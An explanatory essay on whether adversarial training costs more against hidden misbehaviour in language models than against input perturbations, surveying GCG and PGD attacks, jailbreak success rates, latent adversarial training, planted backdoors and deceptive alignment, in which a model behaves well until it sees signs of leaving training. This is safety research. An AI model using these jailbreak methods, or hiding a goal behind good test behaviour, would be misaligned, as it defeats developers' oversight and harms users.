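# Does Adversarial Training Cost More Against Hidden Misbehaviour Than Against Input Perturbations?

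## What adversarial training does and what its cost consists of

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model fail less often. A developer searches for inputs that make the model give a wrong or harmful output, trains the model to respond correctly to them, and then searches again. The adversary is the person, program or second model that does the searching.

Adversarial training grew out of image recognition, where researchers noticed in the early 2010s that they could make a neural network misclassify a photograph by altering it too slightly for a human to see. The usual aim since then has been perturbation robustness, which means correct behaviour on an input even after someone changes it, as long as the change falls within a set that the developers fixed beforehand. AI safety researchers later proposed using the method against hidden misbehaviour, which is bad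 behaviour that a model shows only under conditions its developers have not found. They hope that an adversary could find this behaviour and that further training could then remove it. Whether this costs more than training for perturbation robustness depends a good deal on what one counts as a cost.

### The loop and its objective

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained language models on simple classification tasks, such as telling spam from legitimate email, and then put them through adversarial training. In each round, an adversary takes ordinary emails from the training set and tries to alter each one so that the current model mislabels it, adding 200 attacked emails to a pool that starts out empty. The researchers then train the model on 1,000 correctly labelled emails. Up to 800 of these come from the pool, favouring recent attacks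 and those the model handles worst, and the rest are clean. The adversary has to search again in the next round because the model has changed.

The adversary adds a suffix of ten tokens (words or fragments of words) to the email. In one example, the email is an automated notice about a failed schedule download, and the suffix begins "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". The suffix is nonsense and doesn't turn the notice into an advertisement, so the correct label is still "ham". The adversary finds such suffixes with an algorithm called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It starts from arbitrary tokens and uses the gradient (a calculation of how the model's error responds to each token) to pick out promising single-token swaps. It tries a batch of these swaps, keeps the best and repeats.

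Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole procedure as one optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

In this formula, *x* is an ordinary input, *y* is its correct answer, and 𝒟 is the distribution from which such pairs come. δ is a change to the input, and *S* is the set of changes the adversary may make. *L* is the loss, a number that is large when a model with parameters θ gives a bad answer. The inner maximum is the largest loss the adversary can cause on *x* with an allowed change. The 𝔼 averages this loss over examples from 𝒟, and the outer minimum means that the trainer chooses θ to make the average as small as possible.

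For images, Mądry and colleagues let *S* contain every perturbation that changes each pixel by at most a small fixed amount. For the spam filter, *S* is the set of all ten-token suffixes, and *x* + δ means the email with the suffix attached. A model whose loss stays small for every δ in *S* is by definition safe from every allowed attack. In practice the adversary only approximates the inner maximum, so the guarantee depends on how well it searches *S*.

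### When the failure is hidden

Two things make adversarial training easier in the spam example. The developers chose *S*, which defines where the adversary has to search. The attacked email also keeps the original's label, so it doesn't need a new one. Howe and colleagues state as an assumption that attacks leave the correct label unchanged. This holds by construction for two of their tasks, and they checked a random sample by hand for the others.

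A set fixed in advance can still be very large. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10^47 possible ten-token suffixes, too many for any adversary to try. The adversary can still search the set effectively by following the gradient.

Now suppose someone has tampered with the same filter so that it passes any email mentioning a certain obscure company but works perfectly on all other mail. The developers don't know about this trigger, so they don't know how to choose *S*. A ten-token suffix could in principle contain the company's name, but the trigger could also have been a date in the header, a style of writing, or some combination of facts spread across the message. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) points out that arbitrary features can trigger faults of this kind, that nobody can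 search a model's input space exhaustively, and that adversarial training generally needs examples of a failure in order to fix it.

In the notation above, the objective for hidden misbehaviour would look something like this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{x\in X}\; U(\theta, x)$$

*X* is now everything the model could ever receive, and *U* measures how unacceptable its behaviour on *x* is. There is no longer a fixed set *S*, and a judgement of acceptability replaces the known answer *y*. The objective also no longer averages over examples, since one catastrophic input may be one too many. A developer would add this term to the ordinary training loss, because a model that did nothing might otherwise satisfy it. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes a proposal of roughly this form by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which developers train an adversary to find inputs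 on which the model behaves unacceptably. Hilton (2024) gives the reason for wanting a worst-case objective in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, which is that current alignment techniques are good at improving average behaviour on the kind of data used in training but give no good guarantees about the worst case.

### Backdoors, hidden goals and triggers

The tampered spam filter contains a backdoor, which some papers call a "trojan". *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), defines a backdoor as a modification that makes a model behave differently on inputs that activate a secret trigger, and much as before on ordinary inputs. The spam filter's trigger is the company's name.

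A model can develop a hidden goal without anyone planting it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the base objective, the criterion that training selects for, from the mesa-objective, the aim that the trained system pursues, if any. Training selects on results, so the two can differ as long as they lead to the same results during training. In the paper's toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things get identical scores. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent that seeks red things walks competently to the wrong place. The trigger here is a situation in which the two aims lead to different actions.

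Hubinger and colleagues also describe a more worrying variety, deceptive alignment, in which a model has inferred its training objective and performs well on it as a means to some other end. According to ARC, such a model would behave well unless it found clues that it had left its training environment. The training data may never have contained such a clue.

Experiments on removing hidden misbehaviour mostly use planted backdoors because researchers know the trigger. If a model had acquired a hidden goal by itself, they would not know the trigger, and so could not measure whether adversarial training had removed the behaviour. With a planted backdoor, they can withhold the trigger from the adversary and test with it afterwards. Casper and colleagues, for instance, trained an image classifier on poisoned data until a small patch in a picture produced a wrong label, then ran various kinds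 of training without the patch and checked how often the patch still worked. ARC argues that backdoors are a reasonable stand-in because a deceptively aligned model and a properly aligned one behave alike on typical inputs and differently on the trigger, just as a backdoored model and its original do.

The comparison is inexact in two ways. First, nobody plants a hidden goal, so ARC treats the training process itself as if it were the attacker. ARC concedes that this creates a problem, because an attacker without any limits always wins, while any particular limit may be unrealistic. Second, the trigger comes about differently. In ARC's formal model it is a randomly chosen input. A defender can exploit that by training several fresh models on small samples of the suspect model's behaviour, which will probably not include the trigger, and then checking whether the suspect model disagrees with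 their majority vote. ARC doubts that this would work for deceptive alignment, where the trigger depends on the model's own reasoning and fresh training might well produce the same hidden goal again.

Planting a behaviour may also leave traces that make it unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained on narrow data to instil odd properties, such as false facts about baking or a habit of giving reckless financial advice. Comparing each model's internal activations before and after this training, on the first few tokens of unrelated web text, revealed the subject of the training. An AI agent with access to these comparisons did more than twice as well at identifying the training's broad purpose as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better on the specifics.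 The 33 models were not backdoored in the strict sense, but researchers often plant backdoors with the same sort of narrow training, so similar traces seem likely. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, which suggests that they come from the planting procedure and would be weaker or absent in a behaviour that arose over the whole course of training.

All of this suggests that hidden goals are harder to remove than planted backdoors, but they can also be easier. A person planting a backdoor can choose a trigger as arbitrary as a password, or protect it with cryptography. ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything so precise, though it takes looser kinds of obscurity seriously. Developers can also watch the training process that produced a hidden goal, whereas the victim of a planted backdoor often can't watch the training that produced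 it. So how hard it is to remove a planted backdoor is evidence about how hard it is to remove a hidden goal, but we can't safely assume it is an underestimate or an overestimate.

### The cost formula

The compute that adversarial training uses comes to

**total cost = rounds × (search cost + update cost)**

where search cost is the compute spent in a round on finding inputs that make the model fail, and update cost is the compute spent on training with them. Howe and colleagues split their own bill in this way. Neither part stayed constant in their runs. Successful attacks became harder to find as the model improved, so they raised the number of GCG steps from 8 at the beginning to 64 at the end. The two terms in brackets are therefore best read as averages over rounds.

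By a rough count, searching for an attack can take far more compute than training on it. For a model with *N* parameters and a text of *D* tokens, a forward pass (computing the output) takes about 2*ND* arithmetic operations and a backward pass (computing the gradient) about 4*ND*. Training on an email once takes one of each, or about 6*ND*. A single GCG step also takes one of each, plus about 128 forward passes to test the candidate swaps. Eight steps therefore take more than 1,000 forward passes for one email, and 64 steps take more than 8,000. The search needs less compute than these totals imply, because the part of the email before the suffix has to be processed only once, but it will normally still need more than the training.

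The training update, by contrast, takes about the same compute whether the adversary has found an email that mentions the obscure company or one with a junk suffix. So if hidden misbehaviour takes more resources to remove, the difference has to come from the search or from the number of rounds. The number of rounds depends on how well training on each failure also prevents failures not yet found.

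The formula leaves out two costs, the first of which is lost capability. Casper and colleagues note that adversarial training typically lowers vision models' accuracy on unaltered images, so developers may decline to use it even where it works. The text classifiers of Howe and colleagues, however, usually kept or improved their accuracy on unaltered text. Developers can also offset some of the loss by using a larger model, which takes more compute. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images.

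The other cost is the labour of judging outputs. A program can check a spam filter's answer against the label. When Howe and colleagues tested whether models would comply with harmful requests, they had no such check and had to use another language model as judge. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) aimed at settings where a single failure could be catastrophic, and one of its techniques was a tool to help human adversaries, whose working hours are an expense that a count of arithmetic operations leaves out. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler names the difficulty of telling whether a system's action was good as one of the two main reasons why aligning advanced AI is hard. A search for hidden misbehaviour requires this judgement on inputs that nobody anticipated, whereas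 perturbation robustness mostly avoids it when the correct label is already known.

### Three meanings of "costs more"

The claim that hidden misbehaviour costs more can mean that, for a model of a given size, removing it takes more compute than reaching perturbation robustness. The comparison is fair only if both efforts meet the same standard. Howe and colleagues use attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that make the model fail, and ask, for example, what it takes to hold that rate at 2%. This rate can be measured for suffixes but not for a trigger nobody knows, which is another reason the evidence comes so heavily from planted backdoors.

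"Costs more" can also mean that the cost grows faster as models get larger. Suppose that perturbation robustness costs *aN*^*p* and removing hidden misbehaviour costs *bN*^*q*, where *N* is again the number of parameters. Comparing the costs at a fixed size requires both whole expressions, while comparing their growth requires only the exponents *p* and *q*, so the cost that is lower today can also be the one that grows faster. If removing hidden misbehaviour cost a tenth as much today but *q* exceeded *p* by one half, the two costs would be equal once models had grown a hundredfold. If it cost a thousand times as much today and *q* equalled *p*, it would cost a thousand times as much at any size. Howe and colleagues often express costs as a fraction of the compute used in the model's original training. This is useful here because a cost that grows in proportion to that compute remains the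 same share of it at any scale, while one that grows faster will eventually exceed it.

The claim can also mean that no practical training budget is enough. ARC has proved results in both directions for a related task, recognising a trigger when it arrives. A defender with unlimited compute can do this when the trigger is random and the backdoored model differs from the original on a small enough share of inputs. But if the defender's computing time can grow only as a fixed power of the problem's size, then under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption an attacker can plant a backdoor that changes the output on a single input, and the defender will do barely better than guessing. These are worst-case theorems about detection, so they don't show that adversarial training must fail on the models people actually build. It is also unclear whether any practical budget is enough for robustness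 to perturbations, since Howe and colleagues observe that more than a decade of research has not yet produced a reliable defence against adversarial attacks.

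## What robustness to input perturbations costs

Researchers have been adversarially training image classifiers for about a decade and have measured the compute it takes fairly carefully. Their figures are therefore a good basis for comparison, although the amounts for language models are quite different.

### The multiple for images

The usual adversary for images is an algorithm called projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a small random change to the image, calculates how the model's loss depends on each pixel, and nudges every pixel a fixed distance in whichever direction raises the loss. If a nudge takes a pixel outside the allowed set *S*, the algorithm pulls it back to the edge. Then it repeats the whole step. In symbols:

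$$\delta^{t} = \operatorname{proj}_{S}\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{t-1},\, y)\right)\right)$$

Here δᵗ is the change after *t* steps, α is the size of each nudge, and proj pulls the result back into *S*. Most of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as horse and truck. The standard limit there is a change of 8/255 of each pixel's range, and a typical nudge is 2/255.

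Ordinary training takes one forward pass and one backward pass per image. Each step of the attack adds one more of each, as Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues note in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). Adversarial training with a *K*-step attack therefore takes about *K* + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training. With seven steps, a one-day training run takes about eight days.

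This rule slightly overstates the extra compute. For ten attack steps it gives a factor of 11, but Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the operations in their own ten-step training loop and got 9. An ordinary update takes about as much compute as three forward passes, because the backward pass is equivalent to two. An attack step is equivalent to only two in total, because it requires the gradient for the pixels but not for the model's weights. Ten steps therefore take 20 forward passes, and an extra pass over the unaltered image brings the search for the attack to 21. The update then takes 6, because it uses both the unaltered and the attacked image. The total is 27 forward passes, 21 of them for the search, compared with 3 for an ordinary update. The same arithmetic gives a factor of 7 for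 seven steps.

### Making the search cheaper

Adversarial training needs less compute if the attack takes fewer steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses one step, changing every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, so training needs only about twice as much compute as usual. But FGSM training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the model becomes good at withstanding the one-step attack and suddenly loses its robustness to attacks with more steps. *SORA* (2026) still includes FGSM training as a baseline to see whether other methods avoid this problem.

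Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, found a different way to save compute. A backward pass that calculates how the loss depends on the weights can also supply the gradient for the pixels with almost no extra computation, so their method uses one backward pass to update both the model and the attack. Because an attack still needs several steps to become strong, the method trains on the same small batch of images several times in a row, and goes through the whole dataset correspondingly fewer times to compensate. They report robustness comparable to that of PGD training on CIFAR-10, using negligibly more compute than ordinary training and running 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also used the technique to train robust models.

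*Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that the "free" method still needed the equivalent of more than 200 passes through CIFAR-10, which took over 10 hours. Training on the much larger ImageNet took two days. By then, people could train ordinary classifiers in minutes on CIFAR-10 and in hours on ImageNet. The "free" method added almost no computation per pass, but it needed many more passes than ordinary training. The paper's own "fast" method returns to a single attack step but starts it from a random point inside the allowed set, which makes the one-step attack more useful for training.

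So the factor of *K* + 1 comes from one way of doing the search, and researchers reduced it considerably within three years. They could do this because the target was fixed, *S* was known, the gradient pointed towards failures, and anyone could check a method that used less compute against the original.

### How much robustness the compute buys

None of these multiples achieves full robustness. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the best accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose from 44%, with Mądry and colleagues' model, to 71% in 2023. The best classifiers get nearly 100% of the unaltered images right.

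To see whether more compute would close the gap, Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 models, varying the model size, the number of attack steps and the training loss. They fitted a power law to the best accuracy at each level of compute and found that accuracy grows as compute to the power 0.01. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies accuracy by only about 1.02, which would take a model from 60% to a little over 61%.

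I would not rely on that number alone, for reasons given in the paper. The team trained all the models on one small dataset and could not reproduce a published result despite following its recipe (they got 59.92% instead of 63.58%). Models that also trained on artificially generated images improved faster with scale.

Bartoldson and colleagues took up the artificial images and went much further, training on up to 500 million samples. They fitted a law of this form, which applies when the generated images are as good as real ones:

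$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. *A* and *B* are fitted constants, α and β are now fitted exponents, and *E* is the loss that remains however large *N* and *D* become. The law implied that the previous record holder was too large for its compute budget. By choosing a better balance of *N* and *D*, the team matched that model's robustness with 20% less compute. With more compute, they set a new record of 73.71%.

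Extrapolating the law to human-level robustness gives roughly 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the best AI chips of 2024. Their record model took a little over 10^21. By their estimate, pretraining the original 7-billion-parameter Llama language model took about 4 × 10^22, so human-level robustness on thumbnail photographs would take about 25 million times as much computation. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong by a large factor, but this one would have to be too high by a very large factor for the project to be affordable. The earlier study reached the same pessimistic view of scaling in a different way.

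The law also predicts that accuracy levels off near 90%, and the reason matters for the comparison with hidden misbehaviour. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best model. Human accuracy on the full attacked test set also comes to about 90%, assuming people would classify all the other images correctly. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had erased the original object or produced a fairly clear picture of something else. A model that disagrees with the label on such an image may be right. The assumption that attacks leave the correct answer unchanged therefore fails for about 7% of the test set, even under the standard rule for *S*.

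### Accuracy on unaltered inputs

The record model classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, so it got about one in sixteen wrong on a task where the best ordinary classifiers make almost no mistakes. Developers can adjust the balance between robustness and accuracy on unaltered images to some extent. Bartoldson and colleagues used a training loss called TRADES, which adds the usual loss on the unaltered image to a measure of how far the model's output changes when the adversary alters the image. That measure is multiplied by a weight β (unrelated to the exponent above), and raising β favours robustness over ordinary accuracy.

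Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on the product. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) recommends it mainly for models with security applications, because it can harm performance on ordinary data. As an alternative, the paper explores using more compute when the model answers a query. It found large gains in robustness from relatively little extra compute, mostly in small models that handle both images and text, provided that their training already enabled them to use it. This approach would replace part of the one-off training compute with extra compute on every query.

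### Why text is dearer

PGD works on images because pixel values can change by small amounts, whereas text can only change by whole tokens. An adversary can still use the gradient to choose token swaps that might help, but the gradient is unreliable for such large changes, so the adversary has to test the swaps.

This is why the GCG attack takes so much compute. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Risk Under Pressure* that the optimisation part of one GCG step, including the gradient and the tests of candidate swaps, takes the equivalent of about 131 forward passes. A PGD step takes two or three, so the ratio is about 44 to 65 per step. Text attacks often take more steps as well.

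Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, measured how this affects the compute needed for training. They wanted to make chat models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Refusal training, the method that used the least compute, has no adversary and trains the model towards refusals and away from harmful answers. R2D2 adds a GCG adversary that searches for suffixes during training.

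They also tried two ways around the problem of discrete tokens. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In embedding-space adversarial training, the adversary alters these numbers directly, and like pixels, they can change by tiny amounts. Latent adversarial training does the same to the activations deeper inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers spread through the network and limited the size of the change in each. The altered numbers need not correspond to any text a user could type.

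On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, R2D2 used 6,558 times as much compute as refusal training. Embedding-space training used 9 times as much, both alone and combined with latent attacks. The team also ran refusal training and the combined method on the newer 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The percentages below are attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Model and training | Relative compute | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | Many-shot with GCG |
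|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 2, original | 0 | 16.8% | 17.7% | 27.7% | 20.8% |
| Llama 2, R2D2 | 6,558 | 0.7% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama 2, embedding-space | 9 | 1.9% | 3.0% | 4.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3, original | 0 | 19.7% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3, refusal training | 1 | 3.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3, embedding-space and latent | 9 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.0% |

In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. A language model judged whether each attack worked, but the team's own checks suggest that in some cases most of the "successes" were false alarms, so the true success rates may be lower.

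R2D2 did best against GCG, the attack it trains on. Embedding-space training did better against the other three attacks in the table and used a small fraction of the compute. With latent attacks added to its training, Llama 2 equalled or beat the R2D2 model on all but one of the study's measures. Bartoldson and colleagues also found a factor of 9 for images. Most of the extra compute for text seems to come from requiring the adversary to produce real tokens, and a developer who drops that requirement seems to need roughly the same increase in compute as for images.

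The side effects were fairly small. Llama 2 originally complied with 97.6% of harmless requests. This fell to 93.8% with R2D2 and 96.2% with the combined method. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 fell from 63.8% to 61.3% after the combined training, while refusal training left its score unchanged.

The ratio between 6,558 and 9 is more than 700, yet Sheshadri and colleagues found that the combined method used only about 36 times fewer GPU hours than R2D2. The larger ratio comes from counting forward and backward passes as though the computer ran them one after another. A GPU can test many candidate swaps at once, and it processes a large batch much faster than the same passes in sequence. GCG's passes are also mostly forward passes, which take less computation than backward passes but count the same. These two effects probably explain the gap, though the team does not break it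 down. Someone paying for GPUs by the hour will care about the ratio of 36, but the count of operations is more informative about how computation grows with model size, because it doesn't depend on how well a particular chip handles batches.

### Howe and colleagues: what it costs as models grow

The jailbreak comparison covers two models of nearly the same size. Howe and colleagues adversarially trained models across a much wider range of sizes, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters in the Pythia family and from 0.5 billion to 7 billion in the newer Qwen2.5 family. They tested six classification tasks, including the spam task, and counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the unaltered text correctly.

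Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. When models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training was much more reliable. On several tasks, five rounds with a total of 1,000 attacked examples cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further training brought it below 5% for models of every size.

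Howe and colleagues tested a Pythia model before and after adversarial training that used only 0.001% as much compute as pretraining (the long initial training on general text). Before adversarial training, an attacker using a millionth of the pretraining compute could make the model misclassify an email about half the time. Afterwards, the same attack worked less than 10% of the time. The adversarial training used ten times as much compute as the attack.

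For the largest Pythia model, 0.001% of pretraining is about 2 × 10^17 operations, several thousand times less than the record CIFAR-10 classifier took. The setups differ too much for this to show that robustness takes less compute for text than for images. The image researchers trained their models from scratch with an adversary present throughout, and they were trying to gain the last few points of accuracy. Howe and colleagues started from pretrained language models, gave them a simple yes-or-no task, and let the attacker append ten tokens. A figure such as "9 times" also multiplies an entire training run for images, but only a short final stage for a chat model.

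Larger models learned more from each example and needed fewer rounds than smaller models to reach the same robustness. They still needed more compute, because each pass through a larger model takes more. If the compute needed grows as *N* to the power *p*, then *p* is greater than zero. It may well be less than one, because compute would grow in proportion to *N* if every model needed the same number of passes, and needing fewer rounds should bring it below that. This remains uncertain because the larger models also met stronger attacks sooner. The GCG search reached full strength after 5 rounds for the largest model and after 60 for the smallest ones. All the Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so their pretraining compute is proportional to *N*, and a *p* below one would mean that robustness takes a shrinking share of total compute as models grow.

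### The attacker's budget

A defender also has to consider how much compute the attacker can use. Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute the defender has used for adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the points for each model size lie roughly along a line with a slope of less than 1, so doubling the defender's compute typically less than doubles the compute the attacker needs.

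Suppose the slope is one half. If the defender doubles the training compute, the attacker needs about 1.4 times as much compute as before (the square root of 2) to keep succeeding 2% of the time. If the attacker also doubles their compute, the success rate rises. To double the compute the attacker needs, the defender has to use four times as much, and to raise it tenfold, a hundred times as much. The actual slopes vary, but with any slope below 1, the defender has to increase compute by a larger factor than the attacker does to keep the success rate the same.

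The defender does have one advantage that the slope doesn't reflect, since training happens once while the attacker must spend compute again on each input. The lines also shift in the defender's favour as models get larger. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it, though no model in the study reached that size.

These results apply to attacks resembling the ones used in training. Models trained against GCG also withstood a longer GCG search and BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its suffix one token at a time. When Howe and colleagues moved the adversarial tokens from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their robustness and some smaller ones improved only slowly. When they moved the tokens to the beginning, no model of any size reliably kept its robustness, even though the tokens came from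 the same vocabulary and search algorithm. Training gave very little protection against this change in position, although they ran the prefix test only once for each model because it takes a lot of compute.

The figures above therefore apply only to a particular *S*. A developer who wants protection against prefixes can add them to the training set, but this requires more adversarial training, and each attack will take more compute than a suffix attack did because the search can reuse fewer earlier calculations.

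### How the picture looks in 2026

In June 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how many operations an attack needs before it succeeds on half of a set of harmful requests. They did no adversarial training themselves, but their figures help to show how much protection a developer's safety training provides.

For the Qwen2.5 chat models, the compute needed for a GCG attack rose from 20 to 400 trillion operations as model size grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. That is a factor of 20 for a model about 15 times as large, so most of the increase comes from the extra compute needed to run a larger model, and only a modest part can come from the attacker needing more attempts. The study also tested an attack that takes little compute, which wraps the request in a ready-made disguise such as a role-play story or a simple encoding. The compute needed for this attack rose only 2.8-fold, and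 ten attempts still succeeded 94% of the time against the largest of the three models.

Safety training did not always help, either. Developers gave Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of a 4-billion-parameter model, extra safety training with adversarial prompts in natural language. It was slightly harder to attack with ready-made disguises than the original, but ten steps of GCG succeeded against it 67% of the time, up from 36%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the natural-language prompts in training and the strings of odd tokens that GCG finds. In another family of models, the success rate of the disguises rose from 50% to 67% and then to 90% as the developers added later stages of training. Later training can apparently undo robustness gained earlier, so a full estimate of the effort robustness takes would have to include restoring it.

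These experiments allowed at most ten steps per attack and used models of up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Still, the results fit well with what Howe and colleagues found about prefixes. Training makes a model robust to the kind of attack used in training, but other kinds can succeed nearly as easily as before.

### When people do the searching

The experiment of Ziegler and colleagues lies between perturbation robustness and hidden misbehaviour. They built a system that continues short pieces of fiction, with a classifier to reject any continuation in which somebody gets hurt. Paid contractors acted as adversaries, trying to write passages that described an injury and still got past the classifier. The contractors did not have to stay close to an original text or limit the number of words they changed, so the developers had not fixed a set *S* as image researchers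 do.

The search needed human judgement at every step because there was no fixed set to search and no label to copy. A contractor had to think of a passage, try it, and decide whether it described an injury. Their tool showed which words mattered most to the classifier and suggested replacements. GCG does much the same with a gradient, but here a person chose among the suggestions and made sure the passage still made sense.

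Search effort here is naturally measured in contractors' time. Before adversarial training, contractors took an average of 13 minutes with the tool and 20 minutes without it to find a passage that the classifier got wrong. Afterwards, they took 26 and 44 minutes. The classifier performed as well as before on ordinary text, so there was no sign of the loss of accuracy that adversarial training causes in image classifiers.

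The doubling is a real improvement, but a modest one for a project that wanted its filter to almost never fail. The filter already looked close to perfect on ordinary text, where the team estimated that it cut the share of the system's continuations that were injurious from about 2.4% to 0.003%, near the limit of what they could measure. But a person with the tool could still defeat it in under half an hour. The contractors had some help that nobody would have in looking for a secret trigger. They knew what a failure looked like, and they could see from the classifier's score when a passage was getting closer to one.

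## The case that hidden misbehaviour costs far more

Adversaries can find harmful perturbations with a manageable amount of compute because they know which changes to try and can tell when they are getting closer. People who expect adversarial training to need far more compute against hidden misbehaviour argue that an adversary looking for a trigger has neither advantage. They add that a model can recognise some triggers that nobody else could produce, and that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour later. Theorems based on cryptography support the stronger claim that, for some backdoors, no practical amount of compute is enough.

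### Searching without a gradient or a boundary

PGD and GCG both depend on partial progress. A change that makes the wrong answer slightly more likely raises the loss, and the adversary builds on that change. The tampered spam filter may offer no partial progress. If it reacts only to the company's full name, an email with half the name gets the same score as an email with none of it, so the gradient does not point towards adding the other half.

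The search for an unknown trigger also has no natural end, because an adversary can always move on to longer emails, other languages or stranger combinations of facts. Ten-token suffixes are all one kind of input, so developers who have attacked a model with them for a long time can at least say what they have tested.

Paul Christiano illustrated the problem in 2018 with a hypothetical case in which finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. The tenth failure then takes 17 minutes, the twentieth 12 days, the thirtieth 34 years and the fortieth about 35,000 years. An adversary that runs twice as fast finds one more failure in the same time, and one a million times as fast finds 20 more. Christiano worried that the world is far more complex than any training procedure, so a deployed model will run into kinds of failure that its developers could not find.

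At Christiano's rate, the search cost in the formula doubles with every failure while the update cost stays the same. Howe and colleagues also had to search harder as training went on, but they raised the number of GCG steps only eightfold from start to finish. Christiano's search cost would grow that much after three more failures.

The doubling is an assumption, though, and nobody has measured such a rate for hidden misbehaviour. The illustration also assumes that each failure needs a separate search. If training on ten failures also fixed the next thirty, the total would be much smaller, but the evidence from input perturbations gives little reason to expect this. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, describe the transfer between different search methods as generally weak, and Howe and colleagues' models lost their robustness when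 the adversarial tokens moved to the front of the text.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented on Christiano's argument that developers would have to find every way a model could fail, while one failure is enough for a catastrophe. Shah thought an adversary with enough extra information might find them all, but developers would find it very hard to know that it had. He also guessed that a worst-case guarantee takes orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and that the ratio grows as the environment becomes more complex. A query means running the model once or checking once whether its behaviour is acceptable. Shah called this an intuition and said it was weaker where the training data already covers everything the environment can do, because training then takes many more queries. Christiano replied that verification might add little when the required property is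 easy to satisfy, and Shah agreed that his guess does not always hold.

### What random sampling costs

Shah's guess is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose that one prompt in 10^9 triggers the behaviour and that the adversary can do no better than try prompts at random. The model has 7 billion parameters and reads 1,000 tokens per prompt. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and token, so the compute for one expected find is

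$$10^{9}\times 2\times(7\times10^{9})\times 1{,}000 = 1.4\times10^{22}.$$

Pretraining such a model on 2 trillion tokens takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 8.4 × 10^22 in total. Finding one failure therefore takes about a sixth as much compute as pretraining the model. The table compares this with the compute needed for the gradient searches used for perturbations, on the same model and length of text.

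| Search | Forward passes | Operations | Multiple of pretraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven gradient steps on the embeddings | 14 | 2.0 × 10^14 | 0.000000002 |
| 64 steps of GCG | 8,400 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 0.0000014 |
| Sampling, one trigger in 10^6 | 10^6 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 0.00017 |
| Sampling, one trigger in 10^9 | 10^9 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 0.17 |
| Sampling, one trigger in 10^12 | 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 170 |

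The gradient rows give the compute for one attempt, which may fail, and the GCG row excludes the savings from reusing earlier calculations. Even so, finding a one-in-10^9 trigger by sampling takes about 70 million times as much compute as seven gradient steps.

The search could well take more resources than this. After 10^9 random prompts, the adversary still has a 37% chance of having found nothing. Reducing that chance to 5% takes three times as many prompts, or half of the pretraining compute. These figures include only the compute for processing the prompts. The model also has to generate answers, and somebody has to judge them. If people judged each answer in ten seconds, 10^9 answers would take about 1,400 working years.

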